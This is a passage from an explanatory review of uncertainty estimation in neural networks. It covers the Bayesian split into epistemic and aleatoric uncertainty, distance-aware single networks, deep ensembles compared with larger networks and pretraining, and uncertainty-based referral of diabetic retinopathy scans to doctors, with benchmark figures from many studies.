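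A shortfall of about 0.05 also means the features contained most of the necessary information. Existing detectors did much worse because they had no way to identify the useful features. For networks trained only on ImageNet, selecting the most useful features raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than 0.10 on average. But the selection that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other unfamiliar datasets.

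Most of this evidence concerns scores from single networks. The result on ambiguous photographs could even support the Bayesian proposal, because plausible models should agree that a picture of a cat beside a dog is ambiguous. The case against epistemic uncertainty therefore depends mainly on contraction.

### Does certainty spread beyond the data?

Whether contraction in one place removes uncertainty everywhere depends on the model. Suppose someone measures a quantity y many times, always at x = 1, with a noise variance of 1. One model assumes a straight line through the origin, y = wx, and gives w a prior variance of 1. After n measurements, the variance of its prediction at x is

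x² / (n + 1)

A Gaussian process instead puts the prior directly on functions. A rule called the kernel sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are expected to agree. The common RBF kernel depends only on distance: k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). After the same measurements, the variance at x is

1 − k(x, 1)² × n / (n + 1)

| Measurements, all at x = 1 | Either model at x = 1 | Straight line at x = 4 | Gaussian process at x = 4 |
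|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.9999 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.9999 |

The two models are equally certain where the data lie. Data at x = 1 determine the whole straight line, so the first model also becomes certain at x = 4. The Gaussian process assumes that distant values are nearly unrelated, so it stays uncertain at x = 4 no matter how many measurements are taken at x = 1.

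*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes an even simpler case in which data from one region remove uncertainty elsewhere. Suppose only two functions are possible and they differ at every input. Enough data from one region will identify the right function, and epistemic uncertainty will disappear everywhere. The experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks is similar, because a single layer on fixed features has few weights and enough data can determine nearly all of them. A whole network has weights that the data never determine, such as those attached to pixels that are always black. This contraction of uncertainty therefore depends on the model and prior, and doesn't follow from Bayesian inference in general.

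Even exact Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee that an ordinary network will be more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, it becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on its architecture, which makes exact inference possible on small datasets. D'Angelo and Henning show that with an RBF kernel, epistemic uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density of nearby training data. This relation doesn't hold for the usual ReLU networks, because their uncertainty varies from input to input even before training and their kernel doesn't reflect how far apart inputs are.

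In a test with two clusters of points, uncertainty followed the clusters closely under the RBF kernel but much less closely under the ReLU kernel. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In infinitely wide ReLU networks trained to separate pairs of handwritten digits, the highest uncertainty for a familiar digit was well above the lowest for an item of clothing.

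Networks can have more suitable priors. For example, replacing ReLU with a cosine function gives a kernel close to the RBF kernel. But these successes come from problems with one or two input dimensions. An image has thousands, and distance between pixel values is a poor guide to content because moving a photograph slightly to one side changes many pixels without changing what it shows. Other methods specify the desired functions directly, but they need a set of inputs on which to enforce the specification. Engineers would therefore have to anticipate the unfamiliar inputs, which they had hoped to avoid by using uncertainty.

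A prior that helps detection can make predictions worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with an RBF kernel and then with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel cut the squared error on test data from 0.029 to 0.014, but the model's uncertainty no longer showed where its training data ended. If the pattern continues beyond that data, the model's confidence there is justified. The example supports the first half of the argument against classifier uncertainty, because a good model can predict correctly on an input unlike any in its training data. An input from an unknown class is different, because none of the model's labels is correct for it.

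### Adding a sense of distance

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, worked out what a classifier should predict if unfamiliar inputs may have any label at all. To minimise the worst possible loss, it should mix its usual prediction with an even split between the classes:

prediction = P(familiar) × usual prediction + P(unfamiliar) × even split

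The classifier gave the earlier image patch a 0.936 probability of being sky. If the chance that the patch is familiar is only 0.2, the corrected probability is 0.2 × 0.936 + 0.8 × ⅓, or about 0.45. The formula assumes the worst case for unfamiliar inputs, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is too cautious when a new class resembles an old one, such as a pickup truck shown to a classifier that knows trucks. The formula also requires the probability that an input is familiar, which an ordinary classifier doesn't provide.

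One way to estimate the chance that an input is unfamiliar is to model how common each kind of input is in the training data. But by Bayes' rule, that chance also depends on how common the input is among unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows. Li and colleagues found that a more accurate model of familiar data can be a worse detector. When they degraded a model of ImageNet features, it described familiar images less well but detected unfamiliar ones better.

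Liu and colleagues use distance from the training data instead. The obstacle is feature collapse, in which a network gives very different inputs nearly the same features, as with the cats and dogs above. To prevent it, researchers try to keep distances between features in proportion to distances between inputs:

K₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ K₂ × d(x, x′)

Here h(x) stands for the features of input x, d is a distance between inputs, and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower limit keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch the distances between its inputs. In networks that add each block's input to its output, this approximately enforces both limits.

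Three methods build on this idea:

- SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues, combines spectral normalisation with a last layer that approximates a Gaussian process. According to *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), the extra calculation adds little to the time of a single run.
- DUQ, from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), learns a central point for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one as its uncertainty.
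- DDU fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features after training. Low density means high epistemic uncertainty, while softmax entropy measures the aleatoric part. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, introduced it, and Gal was one of the team.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the three with an ensemble of five networks. They trained all the networks on CIFAR-10, and the table gives the AUROC on three unfamiliar datasets.

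| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| DUQ | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.937 |
| SNGP | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.940 |
| DDU | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.979 |
| Ensemble of five, total entropy | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.977 |
| Ensemble of five, epistemic part | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.972 |

DDU roughly matched the ensemble with a single network, so on this dataset it largely met the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs with little compute. It measured the density of features and did not compare plausible models. DUQ did worse than softmax entropy throughout. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, SNGP also did worse than softmax entropy on Tiny ImageNet, scoring 0.789 to its 0.815.

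These methods had more trouble with larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ reached reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet only after spectral normalisation replaced its way of controlling distances. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) left DUQ out of its ImageNet tests because the method was unstable and used too much memory. Of the 18 remaining methods, DDU was the worst at separating clean ImageNet images from corrupted ones, with an AUROC of 0.675. However, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use one model.

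A likely reason for these mixed results is that the limits preserve whatever measure of distance they start from. Liu and colleagues say this distance should reflect meaning, so for sentences it should measure how similar their content is, not how many words would have to change. No formula for comparing pixels does this for images of lorries and trailers. To classify well, a network must also ignore irrelevant differences, such as a change in lighting, which is harder if it has to preserve every difference between inputs.

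### Small training sets

If contraction is the main problem, Bayesian methods should be most useful when data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) tested this with training sets of 500 to 5,000 handwritten digits. The unfamiliar images showed clothing, letters and characters from other writing systems. The table gives the average AUROC over four datasets of such images.

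| Training digits | Ordinary network, softmax entropy | Bayesian network, total entropy | Bayesian network, epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |

The Bayesian network was far better at every dataset size, and its advantage shrank as data increased. But the epistemic score itself improved with more data, although contraction should make it worse. Over this range, learning better features may have mattered more than any loss of disagreement.

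Several details limit the result. With 500 digits, the Bayesian network was also the better classifier, at 92.6 per cent accuracy against 84.2 per cent. Its training gave the KL term a weight of only 0.1, which resembles the cooling that Bayes' rule doesn't justify. The study also included no deep ensemble. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with networks pretrained on ImageNet, the Bayesian network's lead nearly vanished, with total entropy scoring 0.912 for it and 0.905 for the ordinary network. The epistemic part scored only 0.687. Raina and Schmah suspect that their simple bell-curve prior is to blame, but the result also raises the question of what the epistemic part measures.

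### Does the epistemic number measure ignorance?

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) tested the entropy formula on cases where the right answer seems obvious. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit. The average entropy over these possible coins is 0.72 bits, so the formula leaves only 0.28 bits for the epistemic part. Now suppose the person knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and considers both equally likely. The epistemic part rises to its maximum of 1 bit, although this person knows much more about the coin.

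The formula's numbers correctly measure how much the next toss would reveal about the coin. One toss settles whether a coin has two heads or two tails but reveals little about an unknown bias. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the formula measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

They also object to calculating aleatoric uncertainty by subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty. Before any training, both should be at their maximum, so the difference would be zero even for a fair coin. In three of four tests on digits and CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as training data increased, which it should not do. The split also depended on the method. When the researchers showed irregular polygons to networks trained on rectangles, the Laplace approximation classed almost all the extra uncertainty as epistemic, while a deep ensemble divided it between epistemic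 and aleatoric.

Mucsányi and colleagues measured how much the aleatoric and epistemic parts differ in practice. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For 12 methods on ImageNet, the correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. Some correlation is natural because ambiguous images are rare in ImageNet, which raises their epistemic uncertainty too, but they estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

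Scores from separate sources overlapped much less. A distance between features had a correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary network's softmax score. The usual epistemic score also tends to rise on ambiguous photographs, which weakens the Bayesian reply about them. The researchers caution that their networks were trained on a large dataset, and that the two parts might separate better with less training data.

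Uncertainty was still useful for distinguishing a model's wrong answers from its right ones. On ImageNet, ranking answers by uncertainty separated the two almost as well under the heaviest corruption, where accuracy fell below 25 per cent, as on clean images. However, most methods were only about as good at this as an ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10 the ranking got worse as accuracy fell.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) found a contradiction between the formula and the usual definition. It arises in an example with two regions of inputs, A and B. Labels in A are fair coin tosses. In B, a hidden switch makes every label 0 or every label 1, with equal probability. A single example from B would reveal the switch, but data from A contain no information about it. If all the training data come from A, uncertainty about a label in B therefore stays at 1 bit, however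 much data there is. The formula counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, although Kendall and Gal had defined epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data can explain away.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into noise, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. The example is an exception to contraction, because the true posterior's uncertainty about B never goes away. If a small share of the training data comes from B, the uncertainty eventually falls as the dataset grows. But if that share is one in 10,000, a dataset much smaller than 10,000 examples will hardly reduce it.

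An ensemble can miss almost all of this uncertainty. Young trained eight small networks on a slightly noisy version of the problem, in which the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits. The networks' disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits, because they had all learned the same prediction, close to even odds.

This collapse happens when training teaches every network the correct averaged prediction, for instance by showing it many versions of the problem. A standard deep ensemble learns from one dataset, which may leave its predictions in B undetermined. In a simple linear model of that situation, the variance between members at an input x is

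α² × ‖Px‖²

Px is the part of x that lies outside every direction covered by the training data, and α is the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling α quadruples the variance without changing what is known about x. Young concludes that ensembles measure the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty. The formula is less damaging for detection, because α scales every score within an ensemble equally, so inputs with a larger unfamiliar part still rank higher. Only the size of the scores is arbitrary, which matters when an engineer has to set a threshold or a planner has to calculate with them.

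The distinction between more data and different data also affects how engineers should respond to a high uncertainty score. If a car's perception system is uncertain about trailers crossing the road, a few pictures of trailers taken from the side might help even if thousands more pictures of the backs of vehicles would not.

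## Does an ensemble tell us more than one better network?

Deep ensembles were the most dependable of these methods in the benchmarks, but they were also more accurate than the single networks they beat. Engineers can make a single network more accurate by enlarging it, giving it more data or training it better. If that network then gives equally good warnings, an ensemble's value lies in its accuracy, not in the disagreement between its members.

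### One larger network in place of four

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement adds anything to the uncertainty that each member already reports. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, which is zero for a certain answer. With this measure, an ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

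uncertainty of averaged prediction = average uncertainty of members + variance between members

Suppose one network gives an image patch probabilities of 0.9 for vehicle and 0.1 for sky, and another gives 0.5 for each. The networks' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction of 0.7 and 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.42, so disagreement between the networks contributes the remaining 0.08.

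Abe and colleagues trained five copies of each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and of three architectures on ImageNet. They tested the ensembles on familiar images and on shifted ones, which showed the same classes but came from other collections or had artificial corruptions. The networks in an ensemble disagreed more on shifted images, as the theory predicts, but each network was also less certain about those images on its own. Among images with the same average uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same whether the images were familiar or shifted. Measuring disagreement therefore added almost nothing to the single networks' own probabilities for detecting the shift.

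All these images belonged to known classes, so the experiment concerns covariate shift and doesn't settle whether disagreement helps to detect unknown classes. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 had, on average, 3.2 times as much epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 images, whose classes were unknown to it, as on familiar ones. That ratio doesn't show how much of the difference a single network's uncertainty would have revealed. The credal wrapper's gains in the 2026 benchmark are better evidence that disagreement provides information a single network's uncertainty doesn't.

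In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, a common image classifier, with a single ResNet-18 four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on shifted ones. They also improved on a standard ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with their improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on shifted data. Two equally good ensembles would be about as similar to each other. The ensemble's members thus disagree mostly on images where a bigger network would do better.

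The comparison matched ensembles and single networks on performance but not on computation. A network four times as wide has roughly 16 times as many weights in most layers, whereas four copies of the original network have four times as many. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, and note that it can be hard to train a single network to match an ensemble.

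They also examined whether ensembles perform unusually well on shifted data. Across 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, accuracy on familiar images closely predicted accuracy on shifted images, and ensembles followed the same trend. The same was true of Brier scores and of calibration, as assessed by a measure related to the Brier score. Mixing different architectures in one ensemble didn't help. An ensemble therefore does about as well on corrupted images as one would expect from its results on clean images.

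In a separate demonstration, Abe and colleagues found that exact Bayesian inference, unlike ensembles, had higher variance on unfamiliar inputs even after they accounted for noise. They conclude that ensemble members aren't true samples from a posterior, which leaves open whether better samples would tell us more.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proved a related result for random-feature models, which resemble networks in which only the last layer learns. When these models are overparameterised, meaning they have more features than training examples and can fit every example exactly, an infinite ensemble of them makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members is then the average squared difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's, so it measures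 how much extra width would change the prediction, not how much the data leave uncertain. The result is exact only when training does not penalise large weights. Dern and colleagues saw a similar but less sharp pattern in ordinary neural networks trained on house prices.

### What pretraining added

While some researchers compared ensembles with larger networks, others used pretraining, in which a network learns from a large general dataset before engineers fine-tune it on the task. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) used pretraining to detect near-OOD inputs with a single network, although Lakshminarayanan had earlier helped to introduce deep ensembles.

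The networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10. The best earlier AUROC for telling the two datasets apart was about 0.85. The table compares softmax confidence with a score based on the distance between an image's features and those of the known classes.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy (%) | Softmax confidence, AUROC | Feature distance, AUROC |
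|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, smaller | 87.0 | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| ResNet, larger | 91.6 | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 0.902 | 0.953 |
| Vision Transformer | 91.0 | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| Vision Transformer with ResNet layers | 91.7 | 0.921 | 0.962 |

The Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, already beat the earlier record by about 0.07 with plain softmax confidence. Pretraining and accuracy alone don't explain the gain, because the larger ResNet, with the same pretraining and about the same accuracy, scored only 0.837. Labels also mattered, since a Vision Transformer pretrained without them scored 0.812 by softmax confidence, while one pretrained with them and stopped early at a similar accuracy scored 0.888.

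These scores are excellent, given that the researchers tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 0.96. But "unfamiliar" means less here than in the earlier tests. ImageNet-21k contains many everyday animals and vehicles, so the networks had probably seen the kinds of object in CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning. Pretraining may work partly by making fewer things new to a network. That is useful on a road, but it gives less assurance about objects that are also missing from the pretraining data.

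The results on bacterial DNA, where ensembles had done poorly in 2019, fit this reading. Pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77. The pretraining data included unlabelled sequences from some unknown classes, but none from the classes in the final test. Examples of the unfamiliar classes helped even more. With one labelled image from each, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose to 0.987.

### Which networks rank their mistakes best?

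*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. It mostly used softmax confidence and measured how well that confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones, which is what deferral needs.

To isolate the effect of each training method, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in that method. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce another network's probabilities, most improved how well networks ranked their own answers, ahead of adversarial training and pretraining on a larger dataset. It often helped even when the "teacher" network ranked its own answers much worse than the student did, which the researchers could not explain.

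Some Vision Transformers did best. One could answer 47 per cent of ImageNet images at 99 per cent accuracy, or 80 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large network of another design, had higher overall accuracy than some of these transformers but couldn't reach 95 per cent however few images it answered, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong. Other Vision Transformers trained on similar data did much worse, so architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

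Temperature scaling usually improved the ranking as well. It can change the order of two images because it alters how much the less likely classes count in the softmax. Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs consistently made the ranking worse than softmax confidence from the same network. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), a companion study by the same researchers, tested how well 525 classifiers detect unknown classes. Distillation and certain Vision Transformers again did best, and networks that were more accurate or ranked their mistakes better also tended to detect unknown classes better. Dropout performed well on this task.

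### The ingredients of Plex

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined pretraining with methods from Bayesian deep learning. The team, from Google and Oxford, included Gal, Ghahramani and Lakshminarayanan. Plex's image and text versions both use BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that needs less compute and memory than a standard one. Its members share most of their weights and differ only in small sets of multipliers. The text version adds a distance-aware last layer like SNGP's. The image version's last layer instead models label noise, a form of aleatoric uncertainty.

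The table separates the components of the image version and uses softmax confidence throughout. Every network was pretrained on a huge collection of web images, and all are the large size unless marked otherwise.

| Network | CIFAR-10 (unfamiliar: CIFAR-100) | CIFAR-100 (unfamiliar: CIFAR-10) | ImageNet (unfamiliar: Places365) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.986 | 0.929 | 0.828 |
| With distance-aware last layer | 0.986 | 0.927 | 0.824 |
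| With label-noise last layer | 0.984 | 0.948 | 0.827 |
| With BatchEnsemble | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.987 | 0.946 | 0.834 |
| Plex, large | 0.988 | 0.954 | 0.831 |
| Plex, medium | 0.975 | 0.906 | 0.801 |
| Plex, small | 0.957 | 0.864 | 0.773 |

On CIFAR-100, the added methods together raised the AUROC by 0.025, and the label-noise layer alone accounted for 0.019 of that. On the other two tasks, the methods added almost nothing. Going from the small to the large Plex raised the AUROC by 0.090 on CIFAR-100 and 0.058 on ImageNet. The distance-aware layer didn't help on images.

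Every network in the table was pretrained, so the table can't show how much pretraining contributed. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network without pretraining scored 0.894 on the first task in Mukhoti and colleagues' test, against 0.986 here, but the architecture also differed. Tran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between how well a network did in pretraining and how well it detected unknown classes. They suggest that good prediction may matter more for this task than uncertainty methods do. However, pretraining didn't help networks diagnose eye disease from retina scans, which look very different from web photographs, while Plex's other ingredients did.

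Bayesian methods did better on text. In one task, a chatbot's language model had to recognise requests for services the chatbot didn't support, including some that closely resembled supported ones. On these similar requests, the AUROC was 0.877 for a single network, 0.884 with the distance-aware layer, 0.909 with BatchEnsemble and 0.917 with Monte Carlo dropout. Combining BatchEnsemble with the distance-aware layer, as Plex does, gave 0.890, which is lower than BatchEnsemble alone.

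### Why larger networks disagree less

Larger networks may also leave an ensemble with less disagreement to measure. Kirsch (2024) explains this with a simple case in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. Suppose different networks' probabilities that a patch shows a vehicle have a standard deviation of 0.2. Averages of four networks would then have a standard deviation of 0.1, and averages of 100 networks would have one of 0.02. The individual networks disagree as much as before, but the averages of 100 show almost none of that disagreement.

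Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups of between one and twelve. As the groups grew, their average predictions disagreed less on unfamiliar pictures of house numbers, and the AUROC of that disagreement slowly fell. The fall was small, but Kirsch notes that it was as large as the usual gap between the best methods and softmax confidence.

One hypothesis is that a single large network behaves like a group of networks. A wide layer adds up signals from many units, so a wide network may already average many smaller models. Separately trained copies would then agree for the same reason that the large groups do. Consistent with this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and found that wider networks disagreed less on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same.

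Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network, using a search that chose which weights each would use and rewarded differences between them. The sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, the search was designed to find sub-networks that disagree, so the result doesn't prove that averaging over sub-networks makes wide networks agree with each other. The extracted ensemble's total uncertainty was also worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's softmax entropy.

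Less disagreement doesn't necessarily worsen detection, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the digit experiment, the AUROC on pictures of clothing rose slightly as disagreement fell. However, Kirsch cites other researchers who found a marked decline with similar networks on CIFAR-10.

Width alone does not necessarily remove uncertainty either. Kirsch points to a theory in which infinitely wide networks all learn the same function, but they do so only under certain conditions on their starting weights and training. In Young's linear model, for example, disagreement depended on the scale of the starting weights.

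Later studies found both stronger and weaker versions of the effect. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensemble members nearly agreed in standard-sized networks that process linked data, such as readings from connected road sensors. They agreed even under covariate shift, where errors grew. In language models, the decline in disagreement was gradual. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that disagreement fell roughly as model size raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, so models ten times larger would disagree 17 to 37 per cent less. The ensemble's remaining error fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of what the models got wrong.

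### What the same computing power buys

Defenders of ensembles can cite a consistent record. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared eight algorithms on ImageNet. The two best options for both known and unknown classes were ensembles and a single network trained to make several predictions at once. Ensembles also reliably improve accuracy and usually improve calibration.

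Ensembles beat plain softmax confidence on far OOD inputs, but not every method that trains only one network. The Laplace approximation had already matched the ensemble on far ImageNet inputs. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) makes many slightly altered copies of one trained network in under two minutes. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five networks had the highest accuracy, at 96.6 per cent, but the altered copies had a higher AUROC on both near OOD inputs (0.916 against 0.911) and far OOD inputs (0.951 against 0.946).

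For the same total computation, a larger single network usually performs better than an ensemble of smaller ones. Each Plex model takes about four times as much computation as the next smaller size, and Tran and colleagues found that one larger network tended to do better than an ensemble of four smaller ones, both in accuracy and on an average of all their reliability measures. Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested also predicted text less well than a single model with the same total size or training computation, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Some ensembles did better than the larger model on specialised text unlike much of the training data, such as chess games and chemical formulas.

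Ensembles become more attractive when data run out before computing power does. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, with a fixed amount of training text, three models together performed better than the limit that a single model approached as it grew. However, in a simplified model with fixed data, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that ensembles won at large budgets only until single networks could be much wider.

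Those comparisons mostly measure prediction, and there is less evidence on detecting unknown classes at equal computation. The Plex results allow a rough estimate. Moving from a medium to a large network raised the AUROC by 0.048 on CIFAR-100 and 0.030 on ImageNet, and used about four times the computation. Replacing one large network with a deep ensemble of large networks, which also multiplies the computation, raised it by 0.017 and 0.006, although the large network had less room to improve because it started from a higher score.

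## Did uncertainty make handing cases to people safer?

To defer safely, a machine only has to hand people the cases it would get wrong. These may be familiar but hard, and the machine can keep unfamiliar cases that it would get right. Safe deferral therefore doesn't require a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

### When to refer a case

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Let p be the chance that the machine's answer to a case is wrong. Answering then has an expected cost of p × C_error, where C_error is the cost of a mistake. Asking a person costs C_referral, if the person never makes mistakes. The machine should therefore refer the case when

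p × C_error > C_referral

If misreading a scan is 20 times as bad as using a doctor's time to check it, the machine should refer every scan it has more than a 5 per cent chance of misreading.

For a calibrated network, p is one minus the probability of the chosen class. A Bayesian network first averages that probability over plausible weights, and the rule uses only the average. Suppose two networks both give scan A a 0.6 probability of disease, but one gives scan B 0.99 and the other gives it 0.81. The averages are 0.6 and 0.9, so the chance of error is 40 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. The networks' probabilities differ only for B, so a hospital that referred scans by epistemic uncertainty would send B to a doctor and leave A to the machine, even though the machine is more likely to be wrong about A. Averaging over models can still help by making p more accurate, but the rule does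 not use epistemic uncertainty separately.

A hospital with a fixed number of appointments for referred patients only needs p to rank the scans in the right order, even if the probabilities are wrong. It can refer the patients whose scans have the highest p until the appointments run out.

Suppose a machine misreads 600 of 10,000 scans, and the hospital refers 2,000 of the 10,000 to doctors. If the hospital picks those scans at random, the doctors catch about 120 errors. The other 480 are among the 8,000 scans left to the machine, an error rate of 6 per cent. If the hospital instead refers the scans with the highest uncertainty, and the doctors catch 420 errors, only 180 remain, or 2.25 per cent. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, which turns 300 correct, confident readings into confident errors. The hospital still refers 2,000 scans, but the remaining 8,000 now contain 480 errors, which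 brings the error rate back to 6 per cent.

These figures assume that doctors read every referred scan correctly. With the old scanner, if doctors misread one referred scan in ten, they add 200 errors to the machine's 180, for a total of 380. Referral stops helping if they misread 420 of the 2,000, or 21 per cent. That is a high error rate, but the referred scans are the ones ranked hardest.

### Retinopathy as the test case

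Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, became the main medical test for Bayesian deep learning. Screening programmes photograph many eyes, most of them healthy, so a machine that handled the clear cases would save doctors a lot of work.

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 35,126 retina photographs from a public competition and tested them on 53,576 others. Clinicians had graded each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4. The researchers used Monte Carlo dropout and referred the photographs on which the network's output varied most across repeated runs. For detecting at least mild disease, referring 20 per cent of photographs raised accuracy on the rest to about 90 per cent, compared with 87 per cent when they removed photographs at random.

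They also measured AUC, which here is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, AUC rose from 0.927 to 0.956 when they referred 30 per cent of photographs. On Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs, it rose from 0.955 to 0.978.

The softmax output with dropout switched off was a much poorer guide to which photographs to refer. For mild disease, it did worse than random referral until about 30 per cent of photographs were referred. Leibig and colleagues concluded that Bayesian methods were necessary for their results, and their study was the best early evidence for the claim in medicine.

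The dropout scores also partly matched what doctors would find unclear. Some patients had one eye that clinicians had labelled healthy and one that they had labelled diseased. At one threshold, photographs of these patients made up nearly 20 per cent of the referrals but only about 8 per cent of the photographs not referred. The scores were less good at identifying images that didn't show eyes. Everyday photographs from ImageNet had higher uncertainty on average than photographs of retinas, but the two ranges overlapped. A separate model of the network's features separated the two kinds of image more clearly.

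### A change of country

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, added deep ensembles, variational inference and a test on scans from another country. They trained on the same US competition data and also tested on APTOS, a collection of scans from India made with different equipment. The plain and dropout versions were the same trained network, with dropout turned off at test time for the plain version and on for the dropout version.

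*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with networks about ten times larger. Gal belonged to both teams. Band and colleagues ranked scans by total uncertainty, in line with Chow's rule, because both noise and ignorance of the right model can cause a wrong diagnosis.

Both studies report accuracy on the scans that are not referred to a person, so a method can score well just by making fewer mistakes to begin with. To show how well each method selected scans for referral, the table gives the share of its own errors that fell in the half it referred, calculated from the published averages. Referring scans at random would catch 50 per cent of the errors.

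| Method | Filos, US scans (%) | Filos, Indian scans (%) | Band, US scans (%) | Band, Indian scans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 56 | 52 | 82 | 55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 72 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| Variational inference | 62 | 59 | 81 | 75 |
| Deep ensemble | 67 | 63 | 86 | 70 |

In the 2019 study, dropout was far better than the plain network at choosing which US scans to refer. But these networks were weak. The plain one was 84 per cent accurate, and always answering "healthy" would have scored about 81 per cent, because that share of the US test scans showed no sight-threatening disease. In the later study, which used larger networks, referral caught 82 per cent of the plain network's errors, and dropout's lead shrank from 16 percentage points to 4. The studies also differ in architecture and tuning, so size may not fully explain the change. Still, in the later study an ordinary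 network's own probabilities provided most of the benefit that dropout had added in 2019.

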